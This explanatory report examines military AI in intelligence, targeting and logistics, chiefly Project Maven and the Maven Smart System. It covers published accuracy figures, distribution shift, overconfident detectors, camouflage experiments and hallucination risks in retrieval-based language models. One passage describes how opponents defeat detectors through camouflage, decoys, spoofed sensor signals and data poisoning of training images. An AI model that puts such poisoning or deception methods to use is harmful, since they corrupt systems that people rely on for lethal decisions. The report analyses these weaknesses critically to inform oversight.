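# What military AI in intelligence and logistics reveals: performance, failures, reporting and lessons for more autonomous systems

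## What are these systems, and what counts as a warning from them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence mostly for tasks other than firing weapons. Software marks vehicles in drone footage, sorts intelligence reports, suggests what to strike and with which weapon, and estimates when an engine part will wear out. Most of these systems are narrow AI, meaning they are built or used for one bounded task, and a person decides what to do with the output. Much of the public record concerns the United States, where such use began in earnest in 2017 with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme.

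Armed forces are also developing weapons that select and attack targets with less human involvement, and much less is publicly known about how they fail. The failures of today's advisory systems can help show how these weapons might fail, provided we can tell which failures would recur in a more autonomous system.

### From drone video to targeting

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo that set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, soon better known as Project Maven. The problem it faced was the volume of drone video. That December, Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of video a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Most of the footage was never watched. The analysts spent much of their time counting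 cars or people on a screen and typing the counts into a spreadsheet.

Maven started with six people, none of them an AI expert, under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor. They used deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team wanted a million because altitude, image resolution and viewing angle vary in the field. In early December 2017, just over six months after the project started, analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State received the first algorithms.

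The Pentagon deliberately chose a modest first task. Experts from industry and universities had advised it to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and "occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous". Deep learning fails in ways unlike ordinary software (for instance, changes to an image too small for the eye to see can fool it), and the Pentagon could learn about such failures from miscounted cars with little harm. But Allen already doubted that the stakes would stay low. The same video can help establish whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so whether soldiers may lawfully attack that person.

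Maven's use did move towards targeting, as some of the people in charge had wanted. Cukor had long been interested in tying intelligence more closely to operations. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the work. Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System, combines Maven's detections with other data on a single map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, traces how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and by that measure the project did very well. A cell of about 20 people matched the performance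 of an Iraq war cell that had more than two thousand. This measure does not show whether the system was right about what was on the ground.

The system also began to take in satellite images and radar along with drone video. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into it.

By 2026 the Maven Smart System had become standard equipment. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a programme of record by the end of September, according to *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (DefenseScoop, 2026). That status gives a programme its own budget line and makes it about as permanent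 as a Pentagon programme can be. (A separate programme, also called Maven, has had the status since 2023 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery.) Every US combatant command was already using the Maven Smart System, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) linked the rise to the war with Iran.

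NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, only six months after outlining the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), published by its procurement agency, NCIA. That August, NATO was training exercise staff on the system, which its Joint Warfare Centre called the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

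Tens of thousands of people were using the US system before the services had settled how to train them. Probasco told DefenseScoop that formal training did not exist because the system had not yet been a programme of record, and the services tend to take on training and maintenance only once a programme has that status. She also thought the lack of structure was a large part of why Maven had succeeded.

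### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The Air Force treats it as a command function that commanders must oversee and cannot leave to intelligence staff alone. The full cycle starts with the commander's objectives, followed by developing targets, analysing capabilities, deciding and assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Targeting is called deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan. When a target turns up too late for that, staff use a compressed sequence, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO (2016) adds an "exploit" step between engage and assess.

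Suppose a drone films a truck that might be carrying a rocket launcher. At the find step, a computer vision model marks the truck, and an analyst looks at the marked image. If the analyst agrees, the mark becomes a detection and enters a workflow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026 with three mouse clicks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

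Fixing the target means establishing exactly where and what it is. Staff need positive identification, and they can check it against the target database, the authoritative record of known sites and their military status, and the no-strike list, which names places that forces should not attack for legal or policy reasons. Software helps staff fix the target by showing several sources on one screen, and helps them track the truck if it drives off.

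At the target step the system proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or battery could best hit the truck. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The request then goes up the chain of command through the same software, and someone with the authority approves or refuses it. If it is approved, a unit fires. Analysts then review in stages what the weapon hit and with what effect. This is called a battle damage assessment, and the system can store it.

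So a person makes at least two decisions, whether to accept the detection and whether to approve the strike. AI is used before both. It also affects which objects people consider at all, since an analyst who relies on the model's marks may not look at a launcher that the model failed to mark.

How much of the cycle the software covers is still changing. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and one for command and control are "fundamentally different things". An information-sharing platform generates targets and passes them to people for review, whereas the military would do its targeting directly from a command-and-control platform. The official was watching to see whether Maven's new status would push it towards command and control.

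Stanley says that the Maven Smart System now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September 2026 the US Army gave Palantir $48.1 million to modernise how it manages ammunition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Other systems do predictive maintenance, using sensor and repair data to forecast when a part will fail so that it can be replaced shortly beforehand. This is much closer to what the advisers of 2017 had in mind. A bad forecast mostly wastes money and flying hours, and mechanics and store clerks can often see that it was bad. Yet Stanley, quoted by Harper, said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not good at integrating its supply chains.

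### Decision support and degrees of autonomy

All of the systems described so far are decision-support systems, which give a person information or recommendations and leave the decision to that person. Such systems have existed for decades. Earlier ones followed fixed rules, such as a formula that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same inputs always gave the same answer. With systems that learn from data, it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, object to the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases the software seems to weaken it. The objection is fair, but this report keeps the term because it is so well established.

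Autonomous weapons are at the other end. Nadibaidze and colleagues define them as weapons that, once someone has activated them, select targets and apply force without human intervention. In between, software can display data, rank it, recommend an action, or act unless somebody stops it. The same weapon can also have different degrees of autonomy at different times. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, usually need a person's approval to strike, but Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that strike without approval in the last stage of flight.

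Formal authority is also a poor guide to who is deciding. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a warning on its blog (ICRC, 2024) that people under time pressure tend to over-rely on a system's output, which is known as automation bias. Someone may then launch an attack because the system recommended it, without assessing whether the attack is lawful. A commander with an hour and an independent source can check a recommendation far more thoroughly than one with a few seconds and a single screen, even if both have the same authority to approve it. Autonomy is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much a person can and does check before force is used.

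### Near misses and reporting culture

An organisation can learn from its errors only if it hears about them. A near miss is an error that someone caught in time, as when the analyst notices that the supposed rocket launcher is a water truck, or one that by luck did no harm. Near misses are valuable because they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents without the same harm, but they are easy to keep quiet about.

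*Engineering a Safety Culture*, by the psychologist James Reason (1997), gives the standard account of what makes people speak up. It describes a reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. This depends on a just culture, in which staff trust that they can give safety information without punishment but also know which conduct is unacceptable. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty because he thought sabotage and reckless conduct deserve sanctions. He also described a flexible culture, which lets experts on the spot take over in a crisis, and a learning culture, which draws the right conclusions and acts on them. Together, these four produce an informed culture, in which managers and operators know the current state of their system. Reason equated this informed culture with safety culture.

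He took his practical advice from two aviation schemes, one run by NASA and one by British Airways. Staff are more likely to report when they are protected from discipline as far as practicable, when the scheme keeps their names confidential, and when the office that collects reports is separate from the one that disciplines staff. Quick, useful feedback and an easy form also help. NASA's scheme received over 30,000 reports in 1995. At British Airways, the filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. These figures are good evidence that such rules get people to report, but weaker evidence that reporting made flying safer, because other things at the airline may have changed too and nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented.

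Learning from errors is hard in armed forces because the unit that makes an error often belongs to the same chain of command that would investigate it, and secrecy limits who may know about the error.

### The test for a warning signal

In this report, a failure of an advisory system is a warning signal for more autonomous systems if its cause would still be present, or worse, with less human involvement. Not every failure meets this test.

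Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises told Probasco's team that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed. They reported the problem to the developers, who improved the algorithm. The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. This is a fairly clear warning signal, because a weapon acting alone would face the same weather without soldiers to notice the problem. Outdated intelligence, which was partly to blame for the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to press reports, is another warning signal, since old data would impair an autonomous weapon's targeting at least as badly as it impairs a human officer's.

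Maven was meant to address analyst fatigue. Stanley recalled that people who watch screens for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. Fatigue causes fewer errors as software takes over the watching, so a tired analyst's mistake is, if anything, an argument for more automation.

Some cases are harder to classify. For example, an officer might approve a wrong recommendation because there was no time to check it. Removing the officer eliminates the hasty approval, but the wrong recommendation remains and now takes effect without review. If the problem was misplaced trust in the machine, that trust may shift to whoever decides to switch the weapon on.

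A second complication is that software improves. A weakness of the 2017 object detectors may have disappeared by 2026, regardless of how much humans are involved, so whether better models would fix a weakness is a separate question. Better models are more likely to fix problems with blurred images than problems with stale data or missing feedback.

Applying the test requires knowing the cause, but public evidence about causes is thin. Probasco left out the details of the Maven Smart System because it is in operational use. When DefenseScoop asked the 11 US combatant commands about the change in the programme's status, most said little or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it difficult to establish what part an AI system played in any particular use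 of force without privileged access, and offered their cases as signs of a trend.

The information that becomes public comes from officials, leakers, auditors and critics, who all have reasons to disclose some things and not others. Officials tend to give totals, such as Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days with Maven's help, which doesn't show how many of those targets were correctly identified. Leakers and critics tend to focus on cases that went wrong and seldom say how many went right. Auditors are more systematic but depend on the records an organisation keeps. An admission against interest, such as Stanley's about supply chains, therefore deserves more weight than praise from the same office, and a failure rate deserves little weight until it is clear what was counted and who counted it.

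## How accurately does AI recognise military objects in the field?

Published figures for how often Project Maven's software recognises objects correctly range from under 30% to about 80%. They vary with the year, the place and the weather, and the people who released them seldom explained what they counted.

### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

An object detector is a program that finds particular kinds of object in an image. To build one, people first draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and label each box, for instance as a truck or a launcher. During training, the program produces its own boxes and labels for the same images, and the training software adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the difference between these and the human ones. After many repetitions, developers test the detector on labelled images they kept out of training.

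In the field, the detector works on images that nobody has labelled. It draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Somebody sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A lower threshold finds more real objects but also produces more false detections. The Maven Smart System shows the remaining detections in yellow boxes on satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

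*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology, distinguishes detection, which means locating possible targets, from classification, which means identifying each one. A system can locate an object correctly and still mislabel it. Detection is enough for an analyst counting vehicles, but someone choosing what to strike also needs to know whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a water truck.

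### The public record since 2017

In December 2017 the Maven team tried its first algorithms on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week in, after six updates, accuracy had risen to around 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The article quotes only General Shanahan, who oversaw the project, so the percentages presumably came from his team.

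A less flattering account appeared nine years later in *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people. Drawing on the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. They later got some use out of the software with a contractor's help, and during one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the software labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the next year, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

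These accounts may not describe the same trial, since the one Government Executive reported took place at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. But both accounts concern the first months of use, and the public heard only the better figure at the time.

In December 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a test of a different system, an experimental target-recognition program. It had done well under ideal conditions, but after a change of sensor it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021).

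Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Maven its first large test against a modern army. Manson said in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the algorithms were not very good at first because nobody had adapted them to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had technology companies retrain the models overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. The software then began to find many targets. On the busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, according to Kraus.

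The most widely quoted percentages come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026) was still repeating these figures in March 2026, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

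The analysts' 24-point lead in accuracy does not account for speed. In one case from Manson's book, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a single incident, chosen because the software did well, with no figure for how many false boxes appeared alongside the correct one. It still shows why a commander might want software that is less accurate than an analyst, particularly if the analyst checks the result. In practice, the combined accuracy of analyst and software matters most, and neither percentage measures it.

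According to Manson's book, the success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, and Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. Both findings became public in 2026 but apply to earlier versions of the software.

No newer official percentage appears to be public. CSIS reports that "by all accounts" the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it is judging the whole platform, including its maps and workflows, and gives no recognition rate. Image recognition in general has improved much since 2022, so Maven may well do better than 60% today on common vehicles in clear weather, but outsiders cannot check this. Manson similarly complained to Bateman that, without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not, the public cannot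 judge whether the military is moving too fast.

### Why one percentage is not enough

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers, so its recall, the share of real launchers it finds, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it wrongly flags one in twenty of the 9,900 harmless objects and produces 495 false alerts. An analyst has to check 585 alerts, of which 90 are correct. The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore about 15%.

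This detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a spokesman could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but would find no launchers.

Precision is low here because launchers are rare. If *p* is the share of objects that are launchers, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

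With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the result depends heavily on *p*:

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95% |

The top row resembles an armoured column on a road, and the bottom row resembles a city with a few hidden launchers. Going down the table, overall accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. To reach 90% precision in the middle row without losing recall, developers would have to cut false alerts from 495 to 10, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Raising the confidence threshold would remove some false alerts, but usually some true ones too.

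People in the US military have made an argument to Manson that relies on the same arithmetic. In a war in the western Pacific, they say, commanders could declare an area of sea hostile once commercial ships have had time to leave. An algorithm that can detect ships but not identify them might then be good enough, because even a mediocre detector has high precision if nearly everything in the area is an enemy vessel. But that precision depends on civilian boats having left, and a detector that cannot tell ships apart cannot be used to check whether they have. Manson pointed out that US ships in the area would also be at risk.

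Precision and recall may also explain why one account of Maven's early use describes it as 80% accurate and another as wrong more than half the time. If the software correctly marks 80 of the 100 real objects in a video but also draws 100 boxes around clouds and rocks, it has identified 80% of the objects, and 56% of its detections are wrong. The two figures could therefore both be correct, though the published accounts do not show whether this is what happened.

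The comparison of 60% with 84% has the same weakness. Maven might have missed more objects than the analysts did, reported more that were not there, or found the same objects and mislabelled more of them. A missed launcher can fire on friendly troops, while a false alert wastes an analyst's time or, if nobody catches it, could get civilians killed. The figure of ten wrong detections per square kilometre is more informative in one respect, because it can be converted into workload. Over an area of ten kilometres by ten, somebody has to reject 1,000 false detections. Without the number of correct detections, though, this figure does not give the precision either.

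None of these measures covers errors from outdated intelligence, which press reports partly blame for the Minab strike.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift causes most of the sharp drops in accuracy in the public record. During training, a detector learns whatever visual cues separate the labelled objects from their surroundings. Some are features of the object, such as the shape of a turret, while others just happen to be in the training images, such as yellow dust behind a walking figure. The detector cannot distinguish between these two kinds of cue as long as both predict the label.

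After the move to the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle, which removed the accidental cues, and the success rate fell by more than half. In Ukraine, snow changed the background, and the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Even in 2017, with training video from the Middle East, Shanahan noticed that the place of deployment had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that did not appear in some of the videos.

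For the Air Force test, developers trained the program on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Missiles have a different outline from there, one the program had not been trained on. The test cannot show that the angle alone caused the drop to about 25%, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that such brittleness arises when the training data contains too much from one vantage point and too little from others. A carmaker can fix this by driving around and filming more pedestrians, but armed forces have far fewer chances to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

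Camouflage is a harder case because the other side creates the shift on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured the effect of camouflage under controlled conditions. They took a detector already trained on large, general image collections and trained it further on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none camouflaged. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with it.

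The detector's score is its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. This is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. It combines precision across different levels of recall, averages the result over the vehicle types, and accounts for how tightly the detector's boxes fit the vehicles. The score fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered it most, to 54.1, followed by netting, to 60.4. Both break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface's appearance but leaves the shape mostly intact, lowered the score only to 75.4, although the team could test this camouflage on just four vehicle types.

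In most of these photographs the vehicle was still plainly visible, because they were close-ups taken from the ground. The difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, such as one tank from another, once leaves covered the details. A vehicle fills far fewer pixels in images from a drone at altitude, so the problem there may be finding it at all. The test set was small and came from the web, and the team tried only one detector, so the exact numbers will not carry over to Maven. But a recent detector with broad prior training still lost about 30 points, which suggests that the weakness did not disappear with the first generation of algorithms.

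Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected microwaves, works at night and in nearly all weather, so snowfall and cloud affect it much less than they affect cameras. But Zhou and colleagues, who reviewed about 260 research contributions from five decades, find that deploying automatic recognition in real operations remains challenging. Radar images have grainy noise and geometric distortions, and methods that work on photographs do not always work on them. A useful system would have to cope with new sensors and frequency bands, vehicles in unfamiliar poses, partly hidden targets and electronic jamming, often after training on few labelled examples. Combining radar with cameras, as the Maven Smart System does, should help when the two fail under different conditions, but it helps less against an opponent who hides from both.

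Camouflage mainly lowers a detector's recall, because real vehicles go unnoticed or unrecognised, while a decoy that reproduces the cues the detector has learned lowers its precision by triggering false alerts. An opponent can also mislead a model in use by feeding false signals to its sensors, or build an error into it before deployment by tampering with training images or their labels, which is known as data poisoning. A developer who tests a poisoned model only on ordinary images may not notice the error.

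### Confidence that does not match accuracy

In the Air Force test, the program's overconfidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. It was right about a quarter of the time, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the developers' choice of training data, not the algorithm.

A confidence score is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. Users can then accept the high scores quickly and spend their time on the doubtful ones. If a detector instead gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9 and only 250 are correct, a threshold of 0.8 removes none of the 750 errors, and sorting by score does not separate them from the correct detections.

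This can happen because training rewards high scores for the correct labels on the training images. The score reflects how strongly an image matches the patterns the model has learned, and it can stay high even for a kind of image the model has never seen. Developers can adjust the scores to match observed accuracy, but they do this with data they already have, so the adjustment may no longer hold if conditions change.

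Simpson's numbers come from a general's summary of one test, which omitted how many images were involved and whether 90% was an average score. In 2026 Livingstone described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had been talking about a test of an experimental program. The numbers are good evidence that a model can be badly overconfident after a change of sensor. They do not show how common the problem is among fielded systems or whether an analyst would notice the errors. No comparable figures for Maven seem to be public.

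### What Ukrainian drone makers report

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones for the front that can lock on to a target by themselves. In Livingstone's article, which Air Force Times also carried, he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more" because the targets are all still camouflaged. His operators always give the final command to strike, to avoid hitting civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said it does the same.

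Matviyuk has a commercial reason to praise this technology, so his low estimate deserves some weight. He also favours more autonomy, and said his company is working to reduce the operator's role. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles have left cover. This fits the Dutch camouflage results and the table above, because vehicles in the open are easier to recognise and a larger share of the objects in the drone's view are real targets.

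His estimate is still one maker's impression, without a count of attempts to support it. It also seems to describe only recall, not how often a drone locks on to the wrong thing. The article treats Maven's 60% as confirmation of his remark, but the two figures are hardly comparable, because Maven marks objects for analysts who can look again, often using several sources, while a drone closing on a trench has only a small camera and a few seconds.

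### Does retraining in the field close the gap?

Supporters of military AI can reasonably reply that a low score in a new place is only a starting point, because developers can retrain the detector with examples from that place. Shanahan counted the ability to refine the algorithm among Maven's most impressive achievements. When the software mislabelled something, the analyst corrected it, and the correction became training material. Accuracy rose by about 20 points in little more than a week. In Ukraine, overnight retraining turned algorithms that failed in snow into a system that produced hundreds of targets.

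Retraining clearly helps, and in Ukraine it helped quickly enough to matter. But the 2017 improvement came from one place, was announced by the people responsible for the project, and did not carry over to the next theatre. The drop from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines suggests that every move to a new landscape undoes much of the gain from the last round of retraining. According to *Point, click, destroy*, only about two dozen of the 1,500 or more algorithms that existed in 2021 and 2022 went into use in Ukraine. This also suggests that algorithms carry over poorly to new places, although some of the others may have been built for different jobs. Even in Ukraine, after much retraining, there were still ten false detections per square kilometre.

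In the Dutch experiment, retraining recovered somewhat under half of the score lost to camouflage. Real photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so Stein and colleagues used an image-generating model to add leaves and netting to their existing training photographs. When a quarter of the training images were altered this way, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 points lost. Training with crude black bars laid over the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, so part of the gain came just from including half-hidden objects in the training images.

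The best training method also differed by type of camouflage. The painted images raised the score for foliage by 20 points but did not improve the score for multi-spectral camouflage, which the image generator could not imitate well. After the team tuned the generator on 14 pairs of images and used more of its output, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but the score over all camouflaged vehicles fell back to 64.9. On vehicles without camouflage, all these detectors scored between 85.6 and 87.7, so a buyer who tested them only on such vehicles would have found almost no difference between them.

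Retraining also needs data that armed forces often fail to keep. When the Maven team wanted to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission, and the Navy at first resisted changing this. Analysts can also correct false detections more easily than missed objects. If the model draws a box around a rock, an analyst can reject it, and the model improves. A launcher that the model missed has no box, so it enters the training data only if somebody does the work the software was supposed to save and searches the unmarked footage.

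Time is probably the most serious limit. Shanahan said that it was important to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Many of those were presumably fixed sites already on file, for which a detector's accuracy matters less. But a campaign at that pace could be well under way before an improved model was available to detect moving launchers. The improved model will also go out of date once enemy soldiers learn that nets and branches work as camouflage and use more of them.

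Recognition is harder still for weapons that carry their own detector. Nobody on board can correct its detections, and a drone that explodes on its target leaves footage only if it transmitted it in flight. The Pentagon has tried to adapt Maven's algorithms, which were built to find things like tanks in satellite images, to run on attack drones that look for ships. Developers fed them large amounts of data on Chinese vessels, and in summer 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration in which they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But fitting the software to many different drones proved difficult, and the algorithms arrived late. Manson said that as of March 2026, automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these drones.

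## How reliable is AI at analysing intelligence and proposing plans?

After software marks a truck in an image, somebody still has to work out whose it is, why it is there and what to do about it. US forces now use AI for parts of this work too. The Maven Smart System includes large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft reports. The Air Force has also tested software that proposes battle plans. In the best published result, 97% of one tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of those from human staff, though the test conditions partly favoured the software. No comparable figure for AI-written intelligence seems to be public.

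### From a question to a draft assessment

On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, which does not include the latest secret reports. Developers therefore usually connect it to a search system, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation.

An analyst might ask whether a militia stores rockets in a certain warehouse. The software compares the question with the documents in an archive, typically by converting both into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It then gives the model the question and the best-matching passages, perhaps ten or twenty. The model summarises the passages and drafts an answer, ideally with references that the analyst can open.

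The search may miss a report that spells the district's name differently, exists only as a poor scan, or is stored where the analyst has no access. The analyst can't tell from the draft that a report is missing, because the draft looks just as complete without it.

The search may also favour an outdated source. A 2023 report that the militia rented the warehouse could match the question better than a 2025 report that a charity now keeps food there, because the later report never mentions rockets. Developers can rank newer documents higher, but this may exclude older ones that still matter from the results. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the contents recently.

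The model may invent details in its summary because it generates text piece by piece from likely continuations, which can be false. It might name a type of rocket that appears in no report, or cite a real document for a claim that the document does not support. Such inventions, usually called hallucinations, are hard to spot because they read like the rest of the text.

An AI system can remove uncertainty from a report without inventing anything. "An untested source said the militia may have moved rockets there" might become "the militia reportedly moved rockets there" in the summary and "the warehouse is a rocket store" in the assessment. The system can also write that "several reports confirm" a claim when three reports all repeat the same informant.

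Small error rates add up over several steps. If search, summary and drafting are each correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are correct 0.95³ = 86% of the time, so about one draft in seven contains an error. An analyst who opens the references can catch an invented detail, such as a rocket the source doesn't mention, or a "may" that the summary dropped. A relevant report that the search missed is harder to catch, because the analyst would have to search the archive again by other means.

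### SABLE SPEAR

The US Defense Intelligence Agency was using AI to analyse text and trade networks by 2019. Its SABLE SPEAR project collected information on foreign sources of synthetic opioids (Van Dam, 2019, *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis*). Fentanyl suppliers are harder to track than cocaine suppliers because criminals can make fentanyl almost anywhere, while cocaine comes from relatively few cartels in a few parts of South America.

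A contractor's software looked for connections, mostly in data from the internet and the dark web. Compared with human-only analysis, it found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade in the drug, according to Fortune (2024). The contractor also used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT came out. Brian Drake, then the agency's director of AI and the project's coordinator, said the work would not have been possible without AI.

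These figures count leads but do not show how many were correct. If analysts named 100 people, of whom 90 were traffickers, and the software named 500, of whom 300 were, the software would have found over three times as many traffickers. It would also have put 200 innocent people under suspicion, compared with 10 for the analysts. There seems to be no public data on how many of SABLE SPEAR's leads proved correct.

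Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019) called the tips "solid" but reported that they were overwhelming law enforcement. If investigators never follow up a tip, nobody finds out whether it was correct.

### Language models in the Maven Smart System

Palantir connects language models to the Maven Smart System through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes several of the resulting tools, partly from unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. Another tool searches a library of policies to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Katrina Manson that language models can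 also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends.

Some of these jobs are riskier than others. A second person can check an answer about disclosure policy against the policy document, but an adversary's intentions may not be written down anywhere, so a fluent but wrong interpretation of them is much harder to refute. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another.

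The case for these tools is mostly about data volume and time. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. NGA expects its data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, which its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, gave Congress as a reason for buying more AI (Bredenkamp, 2026). Cameron Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders now see new satellite images within minutes rather than hours, with detections already marked. He also argued that keeping the old way of working is the riskiest choice.

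He has a point, since a report is useless if nobody has time to read it, and tired analysts also overlook sources and drop caveats. AI should be compared with those analysts, not with a perfect one. But the public evidence covers only speed. CSIS writes that the software can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but measures neither. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach, says the department has sharply cut back testing of major weapons systems, which makes it harder to know whether AI-augmented systems work as promised.

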